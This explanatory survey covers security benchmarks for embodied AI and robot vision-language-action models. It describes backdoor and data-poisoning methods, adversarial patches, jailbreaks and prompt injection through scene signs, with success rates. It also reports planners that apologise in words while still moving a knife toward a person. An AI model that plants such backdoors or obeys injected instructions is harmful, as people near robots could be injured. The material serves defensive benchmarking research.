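# Security Benchmarks for Embodied AI: Coverage from Training Data to Long-Term Deployment

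## Embodied AI systems and their security benchmarks

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in a physical or simulated environment through a body, such as a robot arm, a drone or a car. Older robots repeated fixed movements or planned with hand-written models of their joints and surroundings. Newer ones use foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad collections of text, images and video, for part or all of this work. These robots can take an instruction in ordinary language and attempt a task that nobody programmed.

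Foundation models also give attackers more ways to influence a robot. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, point out that a conventional robot reads structured goals and sensor signals, while one with a foundation model may also read signs in the room, retrieved documents, messages from other robots and its own stored history. An attacker who controls any of these inputs may be able to misdirect the robot without tampering with its motors. Security benchmarks are reusable tests that measure how well such attacks work and how well defences stop them.

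### Three designs

Every embodied system runs a loop: it senses, decides, moves and senses again. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the loop is

(u, mₜ, oₜ) → sₜ → hₜ → pₜ → aₜ → rₜ₊₁ → xₜ₊₁

An embodied AI system uses the user's task u, the memory m and the raw observation o to form a representation s of the world. It then produces internal reasoning h, a plan p and an action a. The action changes the robot's state r and the environment x, which supplies the next observation. The main designs differ in how many of these steps an outsider can see.

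In one design, a language model plans a task such as "clear the table" by breaking it into steps or writing a short program, and separate software skills carry out each grasp and release. A person or a checking program can read the plan before the robot moves. Many of these planners are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images as well as text.

A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot actions. *SoK* (Gong, Chen et al., 2026), a survey of robot security and privacy, places language models and vision-language models (VLMs) in a robot's planning module, while a VLA covers both planning and the policy, which chooses executable actions. For a typical arm, each action is seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. OpenVLA, a widely studied open model, divides the range of each number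 into 256 bins and predicts a bin much as a chatbot predicts a word.

The third design plans with a world model, a learned model that represents the current state of the environment and predicts the result of a possible action. Given the state sₜ and a sequence of H candidate actions, it predicts the next H states, which together are called a rollout. A planner compares several rollouts for progress and danger, then acts on the best one. Working robots often combine the designs, for instance by using a language model to split up the task, a world model to predict the results of actions, and a VLA to control movement.

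### One robot, seven stages

*Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of an embodied AI system with a world model into seven stages. An example of such a system is a kitchen robot with one arm, a world model and a long-term memory, whose owner says "put the mug in the cupboard."

An embodied AI system's history starts with data and pretraining. This stage turns recorded demonstrations, household videos, captions and simulator runs into training examples. An attacker who contributes to a shared collection could add demonstrations that present an unsafe grasp as the correct one. The training and representation stage turns those examples into model files, which encode images and words and contain learned rules about how a kitchen changes. At this stage, an attacker could tamper with a downloaded model or with the cost labels that mark some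 outcomes as dangerous. A robot trained on corrupted cost labels may still finish its tasks while breaking safety limits, so ordinary task scores will not reveal the problem.

Once the robot is in the kitchen, state grounding uses camera images, joint positions and the owner's words to estimate the current state, for example that the mug is on the counter, the cupboard is open and a child is to the left. A printed pattern, a misleading note on the wall or a false signal into a depth sensor can make this estimate wrong, and every later prediction then starts from the wrong state.

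Imagination takes the state and several candidate movements and returns a rollout for each. By disturbing the inputs that steer the prediction, an attacker could produce a plausible-looking rollout that leaves out a collision. Trajectory evaluation then ranks the rollouts and passes on one sequence of movements. Even if all the predictions are sound, the robot can still act wrongly if an attacker moves a dangerous path up the ranking or changes the goal. Some robots add a runtime safety checker, which blocks any proposed action or plan that it predicts will cause harm. A checker that reads the same false state may approve the same bad action.

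The execution and feedback stage takes the chosen movements as input and produces physical motion, new observations and logs. An attacker could interfere with the motor commands, or falsify the logs so that a dropped mug is recorded as a success and misleads later training. The seventh stage, agentic extension, covers the memories, maps, documents, tools and software updates that the robot gathers over months, which shape its later tasks. Memory poisoning plants false or malicious content in this store, such as a note that bleach belongs beside the drinking glasses.

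Unlike systems that use a world model, many VLAs expose no separate prediction or planning step. Liu and colleagues argue that these models still encode implicit beliefs about objects and their behaviour, which an attack can corrupt. But a tester has no rollout to record or ranking to inspect, and must infer the damage from what the arm does.

### The parts of a security benchmark

A security benchmark needs tasks, an attacker with stated access and a stated budget, one or more victim systems, a scoring rule, and a baseline for the victims' undisturbed performance. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is one example. It uses four sets of ten tasks from LIBERO, a simulated test of tabletop manipulation, and three tasks on a real arm. The victims are the VLAs OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast. Some attackers may only disturb a finished model's inputs, while others may alter 4% of its training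 data. The scoring rule depends on the attacker's goal, and for attacks that alter training data, the baseline is the victim's success rate with no trigger present.

A paper that introduces a single attack usually has some of these parts, but it rarely tests enough models to show how widely the result applies. According to Li and colleagues, most earlier attacks on VLAs had been tested only on OpenVLA and only in simulation. They ran one attack, which inserts computed text into the instruction, on OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast. It froze the arm in 79% of trials with OpenVLA, 7% with SpatialVLA and none with π0-fast. Testing OpenVLA alone would have made the attack look far more general than it is.

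Task simulators such as LIBERO and the driving simulator CARLA supply scenes, physics and goals, but no attacker. Researchers build security benchmarks on top of them.

Safety benchmarks are harder to distinguish from security benchmarks, since both may count the same broken objects and injured people. The difference is the cause: when a robot fails to detect an obstacle, it is a safety failure if the cause was ordinary error and a security failure if someone placed a pattern in the scene to make it happen. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a safety benchmark, LBJ-Bench, with 91 hazardous household scenes and 12 harmless control scenes. In one hazardous scene, the instruction is to close a microwave while a cat sits in the path of the door, and nobody is attacking the robot. However, the benchmark also rewords its instructions with techniques from research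 on attacks against chatbots, which blurs the distinction between safety and security.

### Basic attack terms

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary inserts or modifies some of the training examples. For example, a contributor might add demonstrations of a robot arm letting go of cups too early. The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of the training set, α = M / (N + M) for M poisoned and N clean examples, so 40 poisoned demonstrations in a training set of 1,000 give a rate of 4%.

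A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. In one test by Li and colleagues, a real robot arm switched to a different task when a blue cube was in view and the instruction contained a set phrase. Someone must plant the behaviour during training, and someone must later present the trigger. A single backdoor can therefore involve several lifecycle stages, as it may enter with the data, go unnoticed during training, activate at state grounding and cause harm through the robot's movements.

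An adversarial perturbation changes a model's input without changing the model. If x is the image and instruction, the attacker supplies x + δ, where the size of δ is at most ε. For example, a faint pattern added to the camera image can make a robot arm freeze. Sensor spoofing feeds a sensor a false physical signal, such as laser pulses that make a LiDAR (a laser range sensor) detect an object that is not there.

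Two further terms come from language models. A jailbreak is wording that gets a model past its safety training, such as a request to play a bad robot. Prompt injection places instructions in material that the robot should treat only as information, such as a sign that tells it to turn left. The robot's camera can read the sign correctly, and the robot still makes a mistake if it obeys.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. An attacker with white-box access knows it fully and can, for example, download an open model and compute a perturbation against its exact weights. An attacker with black-box access, such as a visitor who can only talk to the robot, knows little or nothing about its internals. Gray-box access lies between the two; the attacker may know the architecture but not the weights. An adaptive attack takes account of the defence it faces, which makes it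 a much harder test than an attack by someone unaware of that defence. For example, if a robot compares its camera with its depth sensor, an adaptive attacker fakes both so that they agree.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trials in which an attack reaches its goal, and papers define the goal differently. Li and colleagues use three versions:

- untargeted ASR, the share of trials in which the robot fails its task, or 1 minus the task success rate;
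- static ASR, the share in which the arm stays still;
- targeted ASR, the share of trials with the trigger present in which the robot performs the attacker's chosen sequence of actions.

If a robot drops a mug in 30 of 100 trials and shelves it in the rest, the attack success rate (ASR) is 30% for an attacker who wanted any failure and 0% for one who wanted the mug in the bin. Untargeted ASR is hard to interpret without the failure rate when there is no attack. One of the backdoored SpatialVLA models completed only 19% of the LIBERO-10 tasks with no trigger in view, so counting every failure as a successful attack would give it an untargeted ASR of 81% even without an attack.

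### Why a refusal in words is not enough

Counting refusals of harmful requests, a common safety test for chatbots, can be badly misleading for robots. In *BadRobot*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked a robot planner based on GPT-3.5-turbo to attack a person with a knife. The speech field of its output contained an apology, but the controller field contained the command to move the knife to the person. They therefore check language and action separately, and treat a system as robust only if it passes both checks for every input.

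Later models have not closed the gap. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven frontier models on five harmful tasks, varying only how each model was connected to the world. The models refused 73% of plain text requests, but only 19% in simulation when they saw camera images and commanded the gripper. Six of the models also controlled a real robot this way and refused 18% of 612 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but none of its real-robot trials.

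Missing information does not explain the drop. Given a list of the objects on the table, the models refused to put a lithium power bank into water in 68 of 70 text samples, but they never refused when they had the same list and controlled the gripper. The reverse also occurred. Two Claude models agreed in every text sample to explain how to stab a baby doll, yet the doll task drew more refusals than any other when models controlled the gripper. Five tasks with one wording each are too few to estimate the size of the gap reliably, but results from LBJ-Bench, which has many more scenes, show a similar gap. Ten of its twelve VLM agents judged more than 87% of the hazardous instructions risky when asked, but only two of the twelve refused in more than 70% of runs.

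VLAs cannot refuse in words because they output only actions, so Chang and colleagues count a VLA as refusing if its gripper stays within 3 cm of its starting point and touches nothing. By that measure, VLAs almost never refused. They caused little harm, but only because they could rarely do the tasks, and further training on harmless demonstrations made them both more capable and more harmful. Filtering text requests before they reach the robot is a weak substitute for refusal. The three filters in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) caught nearly every blunt request but few of the subtler ones, although human annotators recognised the intent behind most of those. A robot that does stop may still cause harm by how it stops. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) gives the example of an arm that abandons its task by dropping the bottle it is holding.

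Text can also overstate danger, because a planner may accept a malicious request that requires movements beyond the arm's reach or skills the robot lacks. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the plan and the physical result separately. LBJ-Bench uses the simulator to judge harm. After every step, a program checks conditions such as whether a tissue box is resting on a burner that is on. The majority verdict of three human annotators matched the program's in 98 of 100 sampled VLM-agent runs.

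## Surveys of benchmark coverage

Several research teams surveyed the security of embodied AI in 2026, and some examined how well existing tests cover the field. The most direct check is *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (July 2026), in which Liu and colleagues examined each of the seven lifecycle stages and found no reusable benchmark for two of them, training and imagination. A different team, Liu and colleagues at Wuhan University, counted published attacks and defences instead, and found very little work on robots' memory or on the software and networks that connect a robot's parts.

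### Coverage at each lifecycle stage

Liu and colleagues grade each stage by whether it has a dedicated security benchmark, coverage that is partial or comes from a neighbouring field, or no reusable benchmark. They find no reusable benchmark for training or imagination, and at least partial coverage for the other five stages.

| Stage | Available resources | Missing capability |
|---|---|---|
| Data and pretraining | AttackVLA's poisoning tests; studies of poisoned driving trajectories | Standard poisoning budgets; tests for contaminated synthetic data |
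| Training and representation (no reusable benchmark) | One-off tests of whether backdoors persist | Shared collections of backdoored model files; test suites for auditing adapters |
| State grounding | EVA-VLA (physical variations); SHAWSHANK (malicious text in the scene); studies of sensor attacks | A single suite for spoofing several sensors, linked to the rollout errors that result |
| Imagination (no reusable benchmark) | Measures of prediction quality with no attacker | A benchmark for rollouts under attack; stress tests of physical consistency |
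| Trajectory evaluation | SafeBench (risky driving scenarios); SafePlan-Bench (safety of plans) | Standard attacks on the ranking of trajectories, with fixed sets of candidates |
| Execution and feedback | Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium and safe-control-gym (safety costs) | Measurements of feedback poisoning and recovery time |
| Agentic extension | AGENTSAFE (hazardous instructions); AgentPoison (attacks on memory) | Long-term tests of poisoned memory and tools |

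An adapter, in the second row, is a small add-on file that changes a model's behaviour without replacing the whole model.

Liu and colleagues identify three gaps. The first is that no benchmark measures a world model's predictions under attack. Papers on world models report prediction quality on clean data, and VLA benchmarks measure what the robot does, so neither records the corrupted rollout that leads to the robot's action. A defence could therefore look successful after correcting only the robot's behaviour. For example, the kitchen robot might go back to shelving mugs correctly while its world model still predicted that a mug released in mid-air would stay there.

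The second gap is that no existing safety benchmark measures how often a runtime safety checker approves an action that turns out to be harmful. Existing benchmarks add up penalties for events such as collisions. Suppose a checker approves 80 of 100 proposed actions, and 8 of those 80 injure someone or break something. These benchmarks would record the harm, but not that the checker had predicted all 8 actions to be safe. To measure such errors, testers need logs of the predicted risk, the checker's decision and the outcome for each action. Liu and colleagues found no public benchmark that provides all three.

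The third gap is the lack of shared testbeds for attacks on training and feedback. Separate papers have examined backdoors that survive fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task), compromised generators that contaminate synthetic training data, and false feedback that corrupts a robot's later updates. Each used its own set-up, so nobody can reliably compare the results.

Despite this last gap, the table shows at least partial coverage for execution and feedback, because some benchmarks measure safety costs. None of them tests false feedback, so a stage can count as partly covered even when one of its main attacks has no test.

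### What the coverage table rests on

The coverage table draws on a list of 22 datasets and benchmarks. Fourteen are general simulators, task sets or collections of robot recordings that include no attacker. Among them are LIBERO, CARLA and Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded movements from 22 kinds of robot. Three (Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium and SafeBench) measure safety in simulated control tasks or driving. Only the remaining five address attacks, hazards or physical variation.

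Liu and colleagues describe only some of those five benchmarks as security tests. They present AttackVLA as a benchmark for VLA security and SHAWSHANK as one for jailbreaks through the robot's surroundings. They list EVA-VLA under physical robustness, SafePlan-Bench under planning safety and AGENTSAFE under hazardous instructions, which a careless user could give as easily as a malicious one.

For some stages, the table also lists individual attack papers as coverage, although they are not reusable benchmarks. Its only entry for memory attacks is AgentPoison, which targets the stored memory of language-model agents and is not among the 22 resources.

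The table understates coverage in at least one place. It lists AttackVLA only under data and pretraining, but AttackVLA also tests attacks that disturb a trained model's inputs, and those attacks belong under state grounding.

The list of resources is also older than the attacks it should help test. None of the 22 resources is from 2026, so LBJ-Bench is missing, but 8 of the 25 representative attacks in the same survey are from that year. Benchmarks may take longer to build than attacks, or the search for recent ones may have been less thorough. The survey describes the list as representative, not complete, so a gap in it is only weak evidence that no benchmark exists.

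### Counts of published attacks and defences

Liu and colleagues in Wuhan collected 58 attack records and 61 defence records up to August 15, 2026, and sorted them by attack surface. An attack surface is a place where an attacker can first make the robot's information untrustworthy. One record can cover several surfaces, so the columns below add up to more than 58 and 61.

| Attack surface | Attack records | Defence records |
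|---|---|---|
| Model, data and supply chain | 16 | 12 |
| User instructions | 15 | 8 |
| Context and memory | 2 | 2 |
| Signs, text and other meaningful objects in the scene | 10 | 5 |
| Sensors and perception | 29 | 20 |
| World state and localisation | 4 | 8 |
| Internal reasoning | 12 | 10 |
| Task planning and goals | 17 | 22 |
| Action interfaces | 29 | 46 |
| Middleware, networks and external services | 6 | 2 |
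| Communication between robots | 4 | 4 |
| Execution control and availability | 5 | 18 |

Action interfaces are the code, tool calls and action values that turn a model's output into something a robot can carry out. Middleware, such as the widely used Robot Operating System (ROS), is software that passes messages between the robot's parts.

Sensors and action interfaces each appear in half of the attack records. In the survey's full coding table, 15 records carry both labels, often because a pattern in front of the camera changes how the arm moves. All 29 action-interface records have at least one other label, and 26 also involve the supply chain, the user's instructions or the sensors. The high count for action interfaces therefore mostly reflects where attacks take effect rather than where attackers get in.

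Defences are even more concentrated, with three quarters of the records covering action interfaces. The Wuhan survey attributes this to an engineering preference for a final barrier, since engineers who cannot fully trust the model can still check its actions before the robot moves. Such a check may stop a dangerous movement but miss the false memory that caused it, which can then cause problems again in the next task.

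The defence count also includes work that has little to do with attackers. One of the 46 action-interface records is a method for detecting whether a robot has completed its task, and another helps robots explain and correct their own failures. The team classes 22 of the 61 defence records as adjacent to its main subject, compared with 3 of the 58 attack records. Comparing the two columns directly is therefore risky. Execution control has 3.6 defence records for every attack record, but this does not mean that researchers have tested 3.6 defences against each attack.

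Only two attacks and two defences are recorded for context and memory, and even these counts overstate the work on long-term memory. One attack poisons the worked examples in a planner's prompt, and the other injects malicious instructions through text and images. Neither plants a false memory that a robot keeps from one task to the next. Both defences deal with prompt injection.

Middleware and networks have the fewest defences relative to attacks. One of the two defences checks the structure of commands, and the other detects tampering with messages to a military ground robot. A robot that sends camera images to a cloud model and waits for instructions depends on both middleware and networks.

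### Problems with the tests themselves

A stage can have many published tests and still lack comparable results. In a June 2026 review, Gong and colleagues analysed 96 of 290 candidate papers in detail and identified four weaknesses in how researchers evaluate attacks and defences.

One weakness is that most papers use their own testbeds or adapt existing tasks in their own way. Tests derived from LIBERO provide some common ground, as does HarmfulRLbench, a benchmark from a study of jailbreaks that robots can carry out. But no shared benchmark lets researchers generate attacks, test defences and assess privacy under the same rules.

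Researchers also lack standard metrics, so Gong and colleagues could not compare the original numbers directly. In their review, they instead labelled each attack's effectiveness as high, medium or low, based on the tests in the paper that introduced it. Their table for foundation models lists 25 attacks and other security risks, of which 20 are labelled "high" and none "low", so readers can learn very little from it about which attack is most dangerous.

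Many papers on defences say that the robot still performs well, but few measure how much the defence impairs it. This impairment can itself create danger. For example, blurring camera images to remove malicious patterns might make the robot overlook a drinking glass.

The fourth weakness is limited testing outside simulation. Several recent studies include real-world tests, but it is unclear whether their results would carry over to a robot with a different arm, camera or controller.

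The seven-stage coverage table largely omits privacy, which is half the subject of Gong and colleagues' review. One attack they describe uses a robot vacuum cleaner's LiDAR to pick up speech from tiny vibrations in nearby objects. The robot can clean normally during the attack, so a benchmark that measures only collisions and failed tasks would not detect it.

### Why the surveys disagree

The surveys disagree partly because some list benchmarks and others count papers. A benchmark that tests ten attacks is one entry in a list of benchmarks, while ten papers that each introduce one attack could add ten to a count of papers without producing any reusable benchmark.

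The surveys also sort attacks by different rules. In their list of representative attacks, Liu and colleagues use the stage where an attack mainly takes effect. The Wuhan team tries to identify the first place that an attacker compromises, but its counts also include surfaces affected later. Gong and colleagues choose one of four layers according to where a risk is introduced: the foundation model, the robot itself, the surrounding infrastructure or governance. The same three attacks end up in very different places:

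| Attack | Lifecycle stage in the world-model survey | Surfaces in the Wuhan survey | Layer in Gong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SilentDrift, a backdoor that makes small movement errors build up | Execution and feedback | Supply chain; action interfaces; execution control | Foundation model |
| CHAI, which uses misleading signs to redirect a robot | State grounding | Objects in the scene; sensors; task planning | Foundation model |
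| BadRobot, which uses jailbreaks to cause harmful actions | Agentic extension | User instructions; internal reasoning; task planning; action interfaces | Foundation model |

SilentDrift poisons a robot's training data, which later causes bad movements. One survey classifies it under the foundation model and another under execution. Both choices are reasonable, since a defender could inspect the data before training or monitor the robot's movements afterwards.

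A survey's categories can also hide a gap. None of the Wuhan team's twelve surfaces corresponds to imagination, so the team records an attack on a world model's predictions under sensors, world state and internal reasoning. Gong and colleagues leave world models that generate future scenes out of their main analysis because so little security research covers them. These choices fit the finding that researchers have neglected imagination, but they do not independently confirm that no benchmark for it exists. The seven-stage table also has no separate row for networks or for communication between robots, so the shortage of work there is easy to miss.

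Broader categories make gaps in coverage harder to see. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) divides attacks into those during training and those during use, and concludes that safety benchmarks have not kept pace with the models' capabilities. This division would put state grounding, imagination and trajectory evaluation in the same category, so plenty of work on altered camera images could conceal the lack of work on rollouts.

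A survey's scope also affects how well studied a topic looks. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) draws on more than 500 papers, partly because it includes general AI safety research relevant to robots. One of its tables lists 29 attacks on vision systems such as object detectors and trackers, but none on a VLA. These attacks are relevant to a car that relies on an object detector, but they may not work on a robot that turns images directly into actions. Scope has a similar but smaller effect on memory, which looks better studied in the seven-stage table than in the Wuhan corpus because only the table includes AgentPoison.

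In such a young field, the cut-off date can also affect a survey's coverage. Of the Wuhan team's 58 attack records, 30 date from the first seven and a half months of 2026. Gong and colleagues stopped updating their collection in June, so it could not include papers from July or August.

Finally, labelling papers requires judgement, and people make mistakes. The Wuhan team lists AttackVLA as tested only in simulation, although AttackVLA also tested attacks on a real arm. One wrong label hardly changes a total of 58 but could matter a great deal for a surface with only two records.

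### Paper counts and risk

None of these surveys measures how often attackers target robots in the real world. The Wuhan team warns that its counts show what researchers have studied, and that a heavily studied attack surface is not necessarily more dangerous. Many papers study sensors and actions, partly because VLAs are popular and changes in images and movements are easy to measure. A false memory that causes harm weeks later is harder to study, because the experiment has to follow the robot through many tasks.

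An estimate of risk would need to include how often attackers try a method, how often it works against deployed robots, how much harm it causes, and how many robots it affects. A paper count gives the same weight to a printed pattern that may fool one passing robot as to a compromised software update that could reach every robot in a fleet.

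## Poisoned training data

AttackVLA, the main benchmark for the data and pretraining stage, tests whether an attacker can plant a backdoor in a VLA by altering a few of its training demonstrations. The attack usually works in simulation, but how well depends on the model, what the attacker wants the robot to do, and how the testers define success.

### How altered demonstrations plant a backdoor

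A demonstration records a person steering a robot through a task. It contains an instruction, a series of camera images and the action the person chose at each step. Li and colleagues designed a backdoor attack called BackdoorVLA for their benchmark. The attacker takes a few demonstrations of each task, adds an object such as a popcorn tub to the images and a code word to the instruction, and replaces the recorded actions with those of a different task.

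The victim then trains on the mixed data in the ordinary way. Let f(a | x) be the probability that the model gives to action a when it receives the images and instruction x. Training adjusts the model to minimise

−E_clean[log f(a | x)] − E_poisoned[log f(a′ | x′)]

Here E is an average over examples, x′ is an input with the trigger and a′ is the attacker's action. The clean term is small when the model reproduces the clean demonstrations, and the poisoned term is small when it reproduces the attacker's demonstrations. The two terms rarely conflict because the trigger appears only in the poisoned examples, so a model can make both small by learning its normal task and producing the attacker's action when the trigger is present.

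The poisoning rate α is the poisoned share of the training set. The average loss is (1 − α) times the clean term plus α times the poisoned term, so a higher α gives the poisoned examples more weight. LIBERO has 50 demonstrations per task, so AttackVLA's standard rate of 4% means about two altered demonstrations per task. Very long training can weaken the backdoor. In Li and colleagues' tests, BackdoorVLA's success rose at first and later fell, probably because the model came to rely more on the clean data.

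### AttackVLA's results

AttackVLA includes nine attacks. BadVLA, TabVLA and BackdoorVLA plant backdoors during training, and the other six alter the inputs of an already trained model. The table shows each attack's average success rate over four simulated task sets: LIBERO-Object, LIBERO-Spatial, LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-10. Where an attack was tested with different triggers, the table gives a range.

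| Attack | Method | Score | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Standard image perturbation | Static | 17% | 20% | 2% |
| UADA | Patch in the camera's view | Untargeted | 100% | 39% | not applicable |
| UPA | Patch in the camera's view | Untargeted | 94% | 44% | not applicable |
| TMA | Patch in the camera's view | Untargeted | 100% | 55% | 25% |
| RoboGCG | Computed text in the instruction | Static | 79% | 7% | 0% |
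| FreezeVLA | Image perturbation that freezes the arm | Static | 95% | 73% | 60% |
| BadVLA | Backdoor that makes the task fail | Untargeted | 98–100% | 98–100% | 99% |
| TabVLA | Backdoor that opens the gripper | Static | 95–97% | 74–95% | 93–95% |
| BackdoorVLA | Backdoor that starts a different task | Targeted | 75% | 52% | 48% |

The effectiveness of attacks on a finished model's inputs depends heavily on the model, and varies most for RoboGCG, the computed-text attack described earlier. Li and colleagues attribute such differences to how each model encodes actions. OpenVLA uses fixed bins, SpatialVLA an adaptive grid and π0-fast a more compact code. UADA and UPA need bins or a grid, so they cannot run on π0-fast. The explanation is plausible, but the three models also differ in other ways, and the benchmark does not vary the encoding alone.

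Backdoors that only have to spoil a task or open the gripper work almost equally well on all three models. BackdoorVLA is less reliable because the robot must carry out the attacker's whole sequence of actions. Its success rate averages 82% on LIBERO-Object but only 28% on LIBERO-10, which has varied tasks and few demonstrations of each. On LIBERO-Goal, it ranges from 92% with OpenVLA to 10% with π0-fast. The overall success rate for π0-fast is uncertain because Li and colleagues report 48% in their main results and about 43% elsewhere in the paper.

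Adding an object to a code-word trigger made BackdoorVLA less effective. Its average success rate across the three models was 67% with a code word alone, 46% with an object alone, and 58% with both. Poisoning more of the training data did not always raise the success rate much. As the poisoning rate rose from 2% to 4% to 10%, success went from 61% to 75% to 76% on OpenVLA, from 51% to 52% to 63% on SpatialVLA, and from 28% to 43% to 41% on π0-fast.

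The defences in the benchmark did poorly against BackdoorVLA on OpenVLA. Adding random noise to the images or randomly changing the instruction made no difference. A language model that screened instructions for triggers reduced the attack's success rate from 75% to 55%. A protective sentence at the start of each instruction reduced it to zero, but the robot then failed all its ordinary tasks.

Li and colleagues tried only three of the nine attacks on a physical robot, a Franka arm with seven joints, and only with π0-fast. A printed TMA patch scored 42.5%, TabVLA 20% and BackdoorVLA 50%. TabVLA had scored above 90% on the same model in simulation. The TMA figure is hard to interpret because it counts every failed task, and the models with BackdoorVLA's backdoor failed in 40% of trials even when no trigger was present. If the clean model failed about as often, the patch had almost no effect.

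### How scoring rules change the result

A score that counts failed tasks does not distinguish between backdoors that make a robot fail in very different ways. *TMT* (2026), a study of backdoor detection, shows three backdoors on one LIBERO-10 task, in which the robot should put soup and tomato sauce in a basket. With BadVLA, the arm moves away from the objects. With GoBA, it picks up and carries a box of toxic material instead. With DropVLA, it reaches for one of the right objects but opens its gripper at the wrong moment.

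AttackVLA's untargeted score, 1 − SR, also counts failures that the attack did not cause. *BadVLA* (2025), the paper that introduced the attack of that name, corrects for this by running an unattacked baseline model on the same tasks:

ASR = min(1, (1 − SR_with / B_with) × (SR_without / B_without))

SR is the backdoored model's success rate and B is the baseline's, each measured with and without the trigger in view. The factor 1 − SR_with / B_with is the share of the baseline's success that the backdoored model loses when the trigger is present. The baseline is also tested with the trigger because an unexpected mug on the table can cause even a clean model to fail. The factor SR_without / B_without lowers the score if the attack makes the robot worse at its ordinary tasks, which its owner might notice.

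Suppose a backdoored model succeeds in 10% of trials with the trigger and 70% without it, while the baseline succeeds in 90% with the trigger and 95% without it. AttackVLA's rule gives 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. BadVLA's rule gives (1 − 0.10/0.90) × (0.70/0.95), or about 0.655.

The two rules can give the same model opposite scores. As a baseline for its own attack, *BadVLA* tests a simple form of data poisoning that pairs a fixed visual trigger with random actions. The resulting models could not complete any task, with or without the trigger, so they would score 100% under AttackVLA's rule but score 0% under BadVLA's. The 0% score is more appropriate, because nobody would deploy a robot that never works.

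BadVLA's rule combines harm and concealment in one number, so a score of 0.65 could describe a weak trigger in a healthy model or a strong trigger in a damaged one. Publishing all four success rates would let readers distinguish the two cases.

BadVLA averages between 96% and 98% on OpenVLA by its own measure of attack success, using three kinds of trigger: a block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick. AttackVLA groups it with data-poisoning attacks, but a contributor to a shared dataset could not carry it out. The attacker has to run the training, as an outside contractor might, and change the training objective so that the trigger produces a distinctive signal in the model's vision system.

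### Objects and robot poses as triggers

*Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey by Li and colleagues, sorts triggers into words, pixels, physical objects and robot states. Physical objects are attractive to an attacker who has no access to the robot's software, since anyone can leave a mug on a table. An earlier paper, *Everyday Object Meets Vision-and-Language Navigation Agent via Backdoor* (2024), tested object triggers on agents that follow spoken or written directions through a building. *BEAT*, a paper on backdoors in VLM planners, points out that objects are harder to implant as triggers than words, because an object's appearance changes with viewing angle and lighting.

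*Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces the GoBA attack and BadLIBERO, a dataset for testing such triggers. For each LIBERO task, human operators recorded 12 extra demonstrations in which the arm ignores its instruction, picks up the trigger object and puts it down in a fixed place. The main trigger is a box with a toxic warning label.

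GoBA scores each trial at one of three levels: the arm touches nothing, tries and fails to reach the attacker's goal, or reaches it. With 10% of the data poisoned, both victim models failed nearly all their tasks when the box was present. But π0 reached the attacker's goal in 97% of trials, compared with 58% for OpenVLA. In most of the other OpenVLA trials, the arm reached for the box but dropped it or put it in the wrong place.

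This reverses the ranking in AttackVLA, where the targeted backdoor worked better on OpenVLA than on π0-fast, a close relative of π0. But the two tests used different poisoning rates, and GoBA's target is always the same simple movement, while BackdoorVLA's is a random action sequence for each task, so it is too early to say that one type of VLA resists targeted backdoors better than another.

Zhou and colleagues also varied the trigger, a packet of cookies, in tests on OpenVLA. Plain white packaging raised the attack's success rate from 62% to 77%. Size had little effect, and even a packet with a thousandth of the normal volume worked about half the time. Using a knife, which is hard to grasp, reduced success to 26%, although the arm tried and failed to complete the attacker's task in another 59% of trials. Counting only completed goals would therefore understate how often the knife activated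 the backdoor.

Inspecting the data can catch some poisoned demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues grouped recordings by where the arm finished, which separated out every poisoned recording that ended in an unusual place. The method failed when the poisoned demonstrations put the wrong object in the usual basket. All these tests took place in simulation.

In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a slightly unusual starting position of the robot arm's joints as the trigger, which a camera might never detect. In their scenario, a maintenance technician sets this position during routine calibration. They poisoned 10% of the data for five robot policies, including OpenVLA, π0 and SmolVLA, and tested them on a small physical arm in five tasks, such as opening a drawer and pressing a button. With the trigger, the arm failed in 90–98% of trials. BadVLA's visual triggers succeeded in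 only 54–76% of the same physical tests, although the two attacks had performed about equally in simulation. Changes in lighting and viewpoint, which simulators tend to leave out, probably explain BadVLA's drop.

The scores in this study also include ordinary failures. The reported attack success against the ACT policy on LIBERO's long tasks was 46%, but the backdoored model failed 52% of those tasks without the trigger. If every failure counts as a success for the attacker, the trigger had no visible effect there. The results on physical robots are more convincing because the robots completed 79–97% of their tasks when the trigger was absent.

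The study also suggests why the simple poisoning in *BadVLA* failed so badly. Random movements give a model no pattern to learn, so they act mainly as noise in training. When Guo and colleagues paired their trigger with random movements, SmolVLA learned the backdoor less reliably and got worse at its normal tasks. Reversing each normal movement instead raised the attack's success from 68–76% to 89–92%.

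### No common budget or trigger set

Comparing these attacks is difficult, since each has its own trigger, budget and goal:

| Attack | Trigger | Poisoning rate in main tests | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorVLA | Object and code word | 4% | The attacker's full action sequence |
| GoBA | Box with a toxic label | 10% | The box reaches the attacker's chosen place |
| State Backdoor | Starting position of the arm | 10% | The task fails |

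To compare such attacks, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, reran four earlier backdoors on SmolVLA. They kept the original papers' 2% poisoning rate for TabVLA and SilentDrift but used 20% for State Backdoor and BadVLA. SilentDrift scored 0% on both datasets, which may mean that it is weak against this model or that it needed more poisoned data. Even at the 20% rate, BadVLA's results were unstable, with 38% on one dataset and 82% on the other. The scores come from the model's predictions on recorded images, without running a robot.

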